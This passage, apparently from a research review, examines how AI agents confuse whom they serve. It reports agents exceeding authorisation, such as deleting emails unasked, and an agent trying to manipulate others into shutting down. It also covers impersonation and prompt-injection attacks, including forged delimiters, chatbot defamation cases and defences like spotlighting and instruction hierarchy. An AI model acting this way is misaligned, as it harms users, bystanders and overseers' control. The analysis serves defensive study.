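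Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's standing instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. Adding the ID would also serve as a repair test. They present it only as a partial remedy for Discord, because an agent that works across many services may not have a stable ID to check in each.

Ash could also give a stranger authority without mistaking anyone's identity. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher later edited the document to add "holidays" with special rules. During one holiday, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. When the researcher added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server. Ash had given authority to the document, so whoever edited it could change the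 rules Ash followed. Checking the text when Ash first saved the link would not have caught the harmful rules, because the researcher added them later.

Another agent, Flux, mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. It was talking with Ash on Discord, where Flux's messages appeared in the channel tagged with its user ID. Flux began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Ash described the mistake accurately but didn't step in, and Flux sorted it out after about six minutes. This is the reverse of the Claude Code cases, in which a model's own words passed for somebody else's instructions. Flux could see the correct ID but drew the wrong conclusion, so a reliable label doesn't always prevent this kind of error.

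### Do agents know whom they serve?

Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to agents' lack of a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom the agent serves, whom it is talking to, whom its actions might affect, and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's prompt names the owner, but the agent can't verify that a given message came from that person. They argue that agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, recently or forcefully.

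The attacks on Ash fit this description, but the same study contains evidence that the agents represented some of these differences. Ash compared user IDs, Doug refused requests on its owner's behalf, and Mira turned to its owner for guidance. These agents seem to have had at least part of a stakeholder model but to have applied it unevenly. As with prompt injection, the right remedy depends on whether an agent lacks the information or ignores it. Transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which, and on the benchmark Muses-Bench, failures that looked like confusion between users often had another cause.

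Shapira and colleagues go further and call prompt injection a structural feature of these systems, because the model receives both instructions and data as tokens and can't fundamentally tell them apart. The role-probe experiments support only a weaker claim, because role tags have some effect.

The researchers also report attacks that failed. One agent resisted more than 14 variations on fake system commands and authority tags, and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". Jarvis refused to alter stored emails directly, though it had the technical means. In another test, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claimed to be their real owner, and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected these claims.

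That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the agents checked the story by asking the owner's Discord account, which was one of the accounts the email said an impostor controlled. An impostor would have given the same answer. The agents also rejected every other form of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained control this way.

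These case studies don't give a failure rate, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses, and one success is enough to prove one exists. They didn't record every failed attempt, and several of them had tried to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel trick. The setup was an early prototype with many faults, and both models are now several generations old. The case studies are useful as a list of things that can go wrong, and a company could test its own agents for each one.

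### A test the model sets and marks itself

Ash took a display name as proof of identity. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, found that some models will make up their own proof of identity. They told each of five models that the user was one of its original developers and asked whether it could verify this. All five said they could not. The researchers then had each model write ten questions that would distinguish a developer from an ordinary user, answered them, and asked for a verdict. The answers combined public information about the model family with detailed engineering explanations, and the researchers supplied no login, staff record or other outside evidence.

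| Model | First response to the claim | When asked for a test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Can't verify | Refused to write one | Can't verify |
| ChatGPT | Can't verify | Wrote one, but said it could only show knowledge | Can't verify |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Can't verify | Wrote one | Verified |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Can't verify | Wrote one | Verified |
| Llama 3.2 | Can't verify | Wrote one | Accepted the user as its developer |

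Three models therefore accepted someone as the developer who had shown only technical knowledge. Some of Mistral's questions asked for private details, such as undisclosed datasets. Mistral had no record of the right answers, so it could judge only whether a reply sounded like something a developer would say. Harder questions wouldn't solve this, because an outsider can get good answers from a leak, a colleague or another model.

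The false identity did not bring extra permissions. Qwen and Mistral said the verdict changed nothing about what the user could see or do. Llama claimed to see hidden details of its own system, but it still refused requests for server names and passwords. Llama's refusals are stronger evidence because Abbas and Xu asked it for actual secrets, while Qwen and Mistral only described how they would behave. Abbas and Xu tested the models in conversation and observed no use of tools. They also report one outcome per model, so another run might end differently.

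Even so, the verdict could do damage in an agent with memory. If the harness summarises the conversation as "role: developer, status: verified", the model may treat that line as fact in a later session. In the tests with stored logins, models relied on such labels even when the labels were wrong. Abbas and Xu recommend that every stored role include who issued it, how strong the evidence was and when it expires, and that nothing the model writes be able to change those fields.

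### Exceeding the right person's permission

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, reported in October that agents exceeded their authority in 1,315 of 6,864 runs, or 19.2%. In each of those runs, the agent did at least one thing that the task's description listed as unauthorised. The researchers, from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone too far and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. The 19.2% figure may not show how common wrong permissions are.

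The rate ranged from 10.5% for one setup with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one with GLM 5.3. Overall, it was almost the same with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high (19.1%). By design, the software did not block the forbidden actions, so the figures show what agents do when nothing stops them.

In most of the situations the benchmark covers, nothing would lead the agent to confuse one person with another. In the study's opening example, Emily asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived some messages and deleted others. It correctly identified Emily as the requester and the mailbox's owner, but misjudged how much she had allowed. Reminding it who made the request or whose mailbox it is would change nothing, so this is not a binding error under the repair test.

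Some of the tasks do involve false authority. Zhang and colleagues sorted the pressures on the agent into 14 types. In one, someone without authority argues for the forbidden action. In another, planted text contains an order disguised as a legitimate instruction, and in a third, a forged policy or approval appears to give the agent permissions it doesn't have. The other types include vague instructions, a tempting item next to the right one, and a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one.

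The study doesn't give a rate for each type, but it compares 87 pairs of tasks that differ in whether the pressure came from a malicious text or something more ordinary. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with the malicious text and 23.5% with the ordinary pressure, so malicious texts account for about 43% of the oversteps in the matched pairs. Even in those runs, some agents may have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway, or overstepped for another reason. Wrong pairing therefore probably caused only a minority of the oversteps, and the 19.2% figure doesn't measure the rate of binding errors.

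If the term "binding error" were stretched to cover Emily's case, on the grounds that her agent attached her permission to the wrong act, it would cover every unauthorised action and no longer help anyone choose a remedy. Confirming Emily's identity would not have saved her emails, but asking her before deleting them might have. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest, though agents that ask questions may be more careful in general. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and consulted the user, it asked only after overstepping.

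In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also found that agents exceed their permissions even without an attacker. Each of their 648 tasks offered a permitted way to finish and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. In 86.18% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without breaking the rules, so most of the tasks didn't force an agent to overstep.

### How a chain of agents loses Ana

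Wrong pairing becomes more likely when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes how this can happen with invoices. In Ana's office, it would go like this:

| Step | What happens | What the next party doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana asks her assistant to summarise the invoices in her inbox | |
| 2 | The assistant reads the supplier's email, which asks for a payment | |
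| 3 | The assistant passes the payment request to a finance agent | That Ana allowed only reading, and that the request came from the supplier |
| 4 | The finance agent sends the payment order with its own valid login | That Ana never asked for a payment |
| 5 | The bank checks the login and pays | |

The bank acted correctly, because the login belongs to the finance agent, which is allowed to make payments. The finance agent may also have done nothing unusual, since it received a clear request from an agent it works with. The mistake happened at step 3, where the assistant turned a third party's request into one that seemed to come from Ana's side.

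*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that language models are particularly prone to giving one party the permissions of another, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt. The chat format makes this more likely when it puts another agent's message in the user role. An agent that lacks a permission can also start a new agent that has it and delegate the task to it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried something similar when it posed as the user to a subagent.

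One common principle is that permissions should only shrink as they pass down a chain. If *A*<sub>0</sub> is what Ana allowed, *A*<sub>1</sub> what the assistant may do for her, and *A*<sub>2</sub> what the finance agent may do for the assistant, then

*A*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *A*<sub>0</sub>

Ana allowed only reading, so no later set of permissions can include making a payment. Hardy's statistics file shows why this rule can't cover everything an agent does. The finance agent needs some rights of its own that Ana might not have, such as writing to the firm's accounts. The system therefore has to identify which of the agent's permissions a particular request relies on. Tymshare's compiler had no way to specify this.

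### Credentials that name both parties

Software can carry this information in an access token, which is data that a program presents to a service in place of a password. In the simplest arrangement, the assistant presents Ana's own token, and the service can't tell the assistant from Ana. An on-behalf-of token names both Ana, who holds the permission, and the assistant, which is using it. When the assistant hands work to the finance agent, it exchanges this token for one that grants fewer permissions but still names Ana. A bank that receives the new token can see that the request originated with Ana and that she allowed only reading, so it can refuse to make a payment.

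Much of the needed technology already exists. Abbas and Xu point to OAuth token exchange, an internet standard from 2020, and to a 2025 proposal for authenticated delegation, which would let a service check who gave an agent its authority, and for what, without relying on the agent's word. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires this check at every step in a chain of delegation, so that cryptography links each agent's authority to a grant from a human. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also ties permissions to a purpose, and a program outside the model must approve each upload, email, memory entry or new delegate that the model proposes.

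Standards for agents are at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked basic questions, such as what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys. NIST took comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, reports over 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project.

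In September, NIST completed general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST blog series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. Companies are already adding controls before a standard is finished. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026), published in September, describes an Nvidia platform that controls agents' identity, authority and access while they run.

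### What a valid token can't prove

A token can prove that Ana gave the assistant a permission, but not that she wanted it used in this particular way. If her token allows payments to suppliers and the model follows the email's instructions, the money goes to the wrong account even though every signature in the chain is genuine. *Delegation Without Trust* describes the confused deputy this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A record that traces the payment to Ana could even make it look as if she had approved it.

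Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one from an agent's memory gets the token's permissions, which is ambient authority on a smaller scale. A service may also check a permission only when a task begins. If Ana withdraws her permission an hour later, an agent several steps down the chain may carry on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that such a change has to interrupt agents that are already working.

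Narrow tokens limit all of these problems, but somebody has to decide how narrow they should be. Tymshare's compiler did the same two jobs every day, so an engineer could work out in advance which files it needed. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's sequence of actions isn't fixed beforehand and depends partly on untrusted text it reads while working. If Ana says "deal with the supplier's invoice", a person or a program must turn that sentence into an account, an amount and an expiry date. If the model does this after reading the email, the supplier's new account number can end up in a token issued in Ana's name. Issuing the token before the assistant opens the email prevents that, but nobody may know the invoice amount yet.

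## How does a harmful act come to be pinned on the wrong person or agent?

When a chain of agents makes a payment that a user never approved, the record may still name that user as the payer. Even a chatbot with no permission to take actions can blame the wrong person. When someone enters a name, it can wrongly say that person committed someone else's crime.

### Four accusations

In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had spent years reporting on criminal trials, entered his name and home town into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it presented his articles. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* reports that Copilot described him as a child molester, a psychiatric escapee and a man who cheated widows. All of these were defendants in cases he had covered. Copilot also gave his phone number, his real address and, on request, a route to his home, which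 made the false accusations more dangerous.

Brian Hood helped expose an international bribery scandal connected with Australia's central bank. *Can a 'bot' be held accountable for defamatory statements?* (Sands, 2023) described how ChatGPT reversed his role, stating that he had pleaded guilty to bribery and been sentenced to prison. Hood, by then a mayor, learned of the error from his constituents (Fortune, 2023).

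In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. A Google AI Overview, the summary above the search results, had stated that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and was on the national sex offender registry. iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* reports that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname.

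The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The answer correctly gave his home town and the sexes of his children, but nobody has identified a real crime behind the story.

The repair test separates the first three cases from the last:

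| Person | Whose attribute it was | Effect of correcting the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Bernklau | The defendants in trials he covered | The crimes return to the defendants, and Bernklau is their reporter again |
| Hood | The people who paid the bribes | Hood is the whistleblower again, though ChatGPT may have invented some details of the sentence |
| MacIsaac | A man with the same surname | The whole accusation disappears |
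| Holmen | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | None, because the crime has no other owner |

These verdicts come from comparing the answers with the facts. For a system that searches the web, an outsider could come close to a proper test by saving the pages it read, changing the surname of the other man in MacIsaac's case throughout, and asking for new summaries.

Holmen's case is the hardest to check. *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that The Decoder could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The privacy organisation noyb, which represents Holmen, released a screenshot of the accusation but not the rest of the conversation, in which he had asked about his brother, so something earlier in the chat could have influenced the story.

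### How a crime moves to another name

The computer scientist Simon Thorne gave the usual explanation of Bernklau's case in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Language models learn which words often occur together, and Bernklau's name had appeared for years beside words about abuse and fraud. Thorne had to presume that Bernklau's articles were in Copilot's training data. Proximity can't fully explain the error, because many other reporters' names appear beside crimes without this result.

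Copilot's wording suggests a more specific cause. One answer described Bernklau as a 54-year-old from the Tübingen area who had confessed to abuse. Another, quoted in a broadcast transcript on alugha, described him as a 37-year-old drug addict, escapee and hostage-taker. The different ages could come from two defendants. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's name and print only an age and a district, so the byline of a reporter such as Bernklau may be the only full name on the page. A model linking a name to the defendant's description would then be likely to use the reporter's.

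That mistake could arise in training or when Copilot reads a web page before answering. The experiments on binding labels tested only pairings in the context window, so they don't directly explain associations learned in training.

Hood and Bernklau were both connected to a crime without being the offender. So was James Keene, a former FBI operative who is suing Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. The television series *Black Bird* tells how Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison to get a confession, and that man is serving a life sentence. If Keene's allegations are right, Google's system probably attributed that man's sentence to Keene.

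Shared names can also cause misattribution. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that in 2023 the technologist Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because Bing had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. A search for a name can return pages about both people, and even if each page is accurate, the summary will be wrong if it merges the two people because their names match. The same error can happen when people share only a surname, as in MacIsaac's case.

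A summary can also merge parties whose names don't match. In January 2026, a Google AI Overview answered a search about a Munich publishing house with a confident yes, stating that the company was known for dubious business practices. The resulting judgment, LG München I (2026), records that the first source cited was a law firm's warning about a different business. The warning didn't mention the publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the two businesses, so the connection came from Google's software.

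Later overviews for the same company warned readers not to confuse it with the dubious firm, and they no longer contained the statements at issue. This is about as close to a repair test as a public case comes, though Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, which may have altered other things too. Google also argued that some customers had complained online about the publisher itself, so some of the criticism may have applied to it.

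### How often words and facts get the wrong owner

Lawsuits can't show how common these errors are. Tests of news assistants give some idea, though most of them count swaps and inventions together. In *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC put 100 questions about the news to four assistants that had access to its articles. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to those articles, 13% were altered or didn't appear in the article cited. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a larger study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists rated about 3,000 answers. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them, a category that covers missing attributions as well as wrong ones.

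*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) tests more directly whether a system matches words to their source. The researchers gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. Across 1,600 queries, the tools answered more than 60% incorrectly. Some of the wrong answers were invented links rather than other real articles, so the error rate is an upper limit on how often these early-2025 tools swapped one source for another.

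Transcripts of meetings have a more exact measure, the word diarization error rate:

WDER = recognised words with the wrong speaker / all recognised words

Transcription software typically works out what people said and who spoke when in separate steps, then matches the two by their timing. A small timing error can attribute the last words of one person's turn to the next speaker. In *DiarizationLM* (2024), researchers at Google had a language model read the finished transcript and reassign words credited to the wrong speaker. A version trained for the task reduced the error rate by 55.5% on one set of telephone calls and by 44.9% on another.

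The model had only the text, so it must have inferred from the wording who probably said what. The same habit leads models to mistake a command in a web page for one from the user. Inferring speakers this way helps when people say what one would expect them to say. But if Ben unexpectedly defends a supplier he has always criticised, a model correcting attributions this way could attribute his words to Ana.

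Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) built the *AmbigDocs* dataset from Wikipedia's lists of people and things that share a name. They gave models documents about several entities called, for example, Michael Jordan, and asked where Michael Jordan had studied. A complete answer has to say which Michael Jordan studied where. The models often merged facts about different people or didn't make clear whom the answer concerned. They had been given the documents, so this kind of error doesn't require a false association from training.

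### Accuracy and liability in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires personal data to be accurate (Article 5(1)(d)). noyb (2025) relied on that duty when it filed a complaint against OpenAI on Holmen's behalf on 20 March 2025. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* notes that a breach can cost a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. The duty doesn't depend on how the error arose, so it covers an invented crime as well as a real one attributed to the wrong person.

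The remedy depends on how the error arose. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI has updated its model to correct the claim about Holmen, but noyb fears that the false information may remain in the training data. If ChatGPT invented the murders, there may never have been a false record to delete. In Bernklau's case, the articles exist and are true, so deleting them would remove accurate reporting to fix the model's misreading of it.

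Filtering answers about a person has a similar drawback. According to heise online, OpenAI's position is that a filter would affect everything about the person, including what is true. For Hood, that would hide his whistleblowing along with the false claim that he was convicted. Filters can also fail. Copilot's accusations against Bernklau disappeared after a Bavarian data protection official contacted Microsoft, but returned a few days later. Nieman Lab reported that Microsoft then added an automatic reply stating that he was innocent.

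Bernklau also filed a criminal complaint, which the authorities rejected because no real person could count as the author of the statements. The Munich court avoided this obstacle in the publisher's case because German civil law allows a court to order an end to a false statement without proof that anyone was at fault. The court relied on a company's right to its reputation, since the GDPR protects people and not companies.

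The main dispute was over who had made the statements in the overview. Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites and, like an ordinary search engine, should be liable only after being notified of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the overview contained a newly worded evaluation of the sources and claims that none of them made. The statements were Google's own because Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.

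The court also reasoned that if Google were not responsible, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, since the websites had never made the accusation. It thought Google could check an overview against the linked pages without contacting their owners. Google replied that readers could follow the links themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered that a reader who had to check every link would gain little from the overview. They granted most of what the publisher and its subsidiary had asked for. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

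### Defamation suits in North America and Australia

Few suits elsewhere have produced a decision on who is responsible. Accounts differ on how Hood's case ended. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported that OpenAI settled and agreed to remove the false content. Hood told his local newspaper, The Courier, that cost was a huge factor in giving up (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). Both could be true if OpenAI corrected the answers but paid no damages. MacIsaac sued Google for 1.5 million dollars in February 2026 and withdrew the suit on 29 July, before any court had tested his claims (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

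OpenAI won the first major American AI defamation case in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and the summary named the radio host Mark Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, as a defendant accused of fraud and embezzlement. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that the facts were weak for Walters because only the journalist received the statement, had seen several warnings about errors, and concluded that it was false before acting on it. Walters could also show no damages that a court could award. Someone whose customers read and believe a false summary would have a stronger case. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes one such company, Wolf River Electric, which blames cancelled contracts on a false claim that the state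 had sued it.

Two later suits against Google have survived attempts to dismiss them. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in Delaware Superior Court, the activist Robby Starbuck lists 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including accusations of rape and a criminal record. Some involve an ex-wife who doesn't exist. Starbuck alleges that the tools also made up their sources, so by his account most of the case concerns invention. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's reply that Starbuck had misused the tools to produce the statements and had not named anyone misled by them.

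American defamation law makes such cases difficult for public figures, who must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff has to show this state of mind in the particular people responsible for the publication. No employee reads an AI answer before it appears, so at first there may be nobody at the company who knew it was false.

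A victim's complaint can matter when a court decides whether a case may continue. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. The Delaware court thought the letters might have reached the people who could have acted but did nothing, and it allowed the case to continue in July 2026. Keene says he complained to Google in May and June 2025 and that false statements kept appearing until September 2026. A federal judge let part of his suit go ahead that month, as Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports. Neither court has decided whether Google is liable.

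The Delaware ruling also accepted, for the time being, Starbuck's figure of 2,843,917 people who had received false statements, which came from Google's AI. Google objected that Starbuck could not reasonably call the system a habitual source of falsehoods and then rely on its count. The judge agreed only that the question needed evidence, because a claim only has to be possible at this stage.

### Whose name is in the log

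A false answer about Bernklau at least appears under Copilot's name. When an agent acts in another program, the record of the act may contain only a person's name. Suppose Ben asks the assistant to cancel one of his orders, and it cancels the wrong one:

1. The assistant signs in to the ordering system with Ben's login.
2. The system checks the login and accepts the request.
3. It records the time, the cancelled order and the account, which is Ben's.
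4. A week later, a manager reads that Ben cancelled the order.

Every entry correctly records which account the request used. The binding error occurs at the last step, when the manager assumes the account's owner performed the action. A single account field can't show who requested an action, which program carried it out, and whether the person wanted the result.

Logs can also identify the wrong person. In the stored-login tests, an agent bought earbuds with another user's saved card. A real shop's records would show the card owner's name, even though the owner neither asked for the purchase nor knew about it. The harness's log can also misidentify the source of a message if it records an automatic message as something the user typed.

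The same ambiguity can protect someone who deserves the blame. If Ben cancelled the order himself and then says that the assistant did it, no one can disprove his claim from the ordering system alone. An investigator would need to check the harness's record of tool calls for a matching request from the assistant at that time.

### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When several agents share a task, even a complete log may not make clear which one went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turned this problem into a test with Who&When, a dataset of logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error.

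The definition of a decisive error is close to the repair test. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ<sub>(*i*,*t*)</sub> be the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* replaced by a correct one. The error is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sub>(*i*,*t*)</sub>) = 0

If several steps meet this condition, the earliest counts as the decisive error. The definition covers every kind of mistake, so a decisive error may be a bad calculation rather than a wrong pairing. But a tool that names the wrong agent makes a binding error itself, because it pairs the act with an agent that didn't do it.

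Zhang, Yin and colleagues had language models identify which agent made an error, and at which step, in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly halving it and choosing the half with the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Reading the whole log at once was better for identifying the agent, and going step by step was better for finding the step. An engineer who relied on the most accurate method for identifying the agent would have corrected the wrong one nearly half the time.

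*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) later improved on this by having a model infer the hidden cause of a failure, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then have succeeded. Accuracy in finding the right step rose from 16.67% to 47.46% on the part of Who&When with automatically designed systems, and from 12.07% to 29.31% on the part with hand-built systems.

*AgenTracer* (2025) addressed the shortage of labelled failures by planting faults in successful runs, so that the step to blame was known, and by replaying failed runs with corrections. A small model trained on the results did better on Who&When than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which were leading models at the time. Today's models may be better at the task without special training.

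Better models won't remove the difficulty of blaming one agent for a failure with two causes. The assistant and the finance agent together paid the supplier without Ana's approval, and correcting either one would have prevented the payment. The earliest-step rule puts all the blame on the assistant, although the company might have more reason to change the finance agent, since it would also make payments requested by any other confused assistant. A single label per failure works for a benchmark, but it can hide a second fault that needs fixing.

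### User, deployer or developer

Identifying the agent that caused a harm doesn't settle who is accountable for it. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this argument in 2024. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) uses the case to argue that liability is one of the main ways the public can demand accuracy from companies.

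The deployer, the business that puts an agent to work, has the weakest excuse when the error depends on things it controls. Ana's firm chose to have the assistant use Ben's login and to have the ordering system record only that login. But the firm can't inspect or retrain the model, and it may have had no way to know that the model mixes up similar orders.

That points to the developer, who can test the model and change it. Developers reply that nobody can check in advance what a model will write about every person. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* explains that OpenAI relied on its warnings in that case and suggested that "probabilistic" outputs can never really count as statements of fact. The argument about scale has force before anyone complains, but much less once the company knows the name, the false claim and the source. Even the Munich court was willing to consider a duty to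 check that begins with a complaint. The argument from probability is weaker, because readers see a sentence about a person, and the way a program chose the words doesn't change what the sentence means.

Users also bear some responsibility. Someone who steers a chatbot towards an accusation helps to produce it, and someone who acts on an answer can check it first. The First Nation that cancelled MacIsaac's concert accepted this responsibility and apologised publicly. A user who switches off an agent's permission prompts knowingly takes on a risk. But users can only check what the software shows them, and Ben never saw which order the assistant had selected.

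The person who gets the blame often lacks the evidence to contest it. Ben's employer has the ordering system's log, and either the employer or the developer may have the record of the assistant's tool calls. To show that he didn't cancel the order, Ben needs one of them to have kept that record and to let him see it.

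## What keeps speakers, data and permissions correctly matched?

A complete log can clear Ben after the assistant cancels the wrong order, but it doesn't prevent the error. Preventing it requires keeping each message, record and permission labeled with its owner while the agent works. Engineers have built these labels into the text the model reads, the model's training, its internal vectors, and software outside the model. The placement affects who can forge a label and whether the model can ignore it.

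### Marks in the text

The easiest remedy is to mark outside text before the model reads it and tell the model what the mark means. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) compares three ways of doing this. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after a document. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the supplier's email might begin "Please^pay^this^invoice". Encoding turns the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read unaided. In each version, the system message tells the model not to obey any instructions in the marked text.

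Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised them without protection, roughly 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. Delimiters about halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. But GPT-3.5-Turbo often misread encoded text and did much worse at ordinary tasks when the input was encoded, so they recommended encoding only for stronger models such as GPT-4.

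An attacker who knows the marks can try to forge them. Delimiters are easy to forge because the attacker can type the closing symbol and write a command after it. For datamarking, the software can pick a new random marker each time. If it draws *k* characters from a set of *N*, a single guess is right with probability 1/*N*<sup>*k*</sup>. A badly chosen encoding can help the attacker. ROT13, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places along, and applying it twice restores the original text. If an attacker sends a command already in ROT13, the software's encoding step will turn it into plain English.

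Hines and colleagues admitted that they didn't know exactly why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes most of the effect to broken tokens. In that paper's version, software inserted a marker into emails every eight characters, which split the phrases that usually trigger an injection into unfamiliar pieces. If that is the main reason, the markers work more by garbling the attack than by identifying its source, and they would do little about an honest supplier's plain request, which contains no trigger phrase.

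*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) evaluates spotlighting on two recent open models with AgentDojo, the simulated workplace test. Attacks on Gemma-4-12B succeeded 43.9% of the time with spotlighting and 39.5% without it. For Nemotron-3-Nano, the rates were 11.4% and 11.7%. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because these attacks aim to trigger real actions rather than a single word. But they suggest that marks alone are weak protection for an agent.

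Hines and colleagues compared the problem to early telephone networks, which sent control signals as tones on the same line as the callers' voices. People who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate network. In 2024 the researchers saw no straightforward way to give a language model a similar separate channel.

### Training on ranked instructions

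Training can teach a model how to use the role tags it already receives. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results, and describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. In one kind, the lower-ranking instruction was compatible with the higher-ranking one, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to use Spanish, and the model learned to follow both. In the other kind, the two instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one.

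Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which the training data didn't include, rose by more than 30%. The model also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore every instruction in web pages and other tool results. That rule protects Ana from a thief, but it hinders the assistant when she asks it to reset a password and the next step arrives by email.

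OpenAI's newer training set comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. They state the ranking as a procedure. Let *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> be the set of replies that the higher-ranking roles still allow, and *C*<sub>*i*</sub> the set that satisfies role *i*. Then

*B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>*i*</sub> if any reply is in both sets, and *B*<sub>*i*</sub> = *B*<sub>*i*−1</sub> otherwise.

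If the system message bans the word "pixel" and the user asks what a pixel is, the model should define it without using the word, because that satisfies both instructions. If no reply can satisfy both, the model ignores the user's.

Each training task is easy apart from the conflict between higher- and lower-ranking messages, so a model that fails has probably ranked them wrongly. A short program grades the reply. During training, a second model writes the lower-ranking message and gets several attempts to find one that makes the current version of the first model fail. Some tasks only look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message describes as not confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831.

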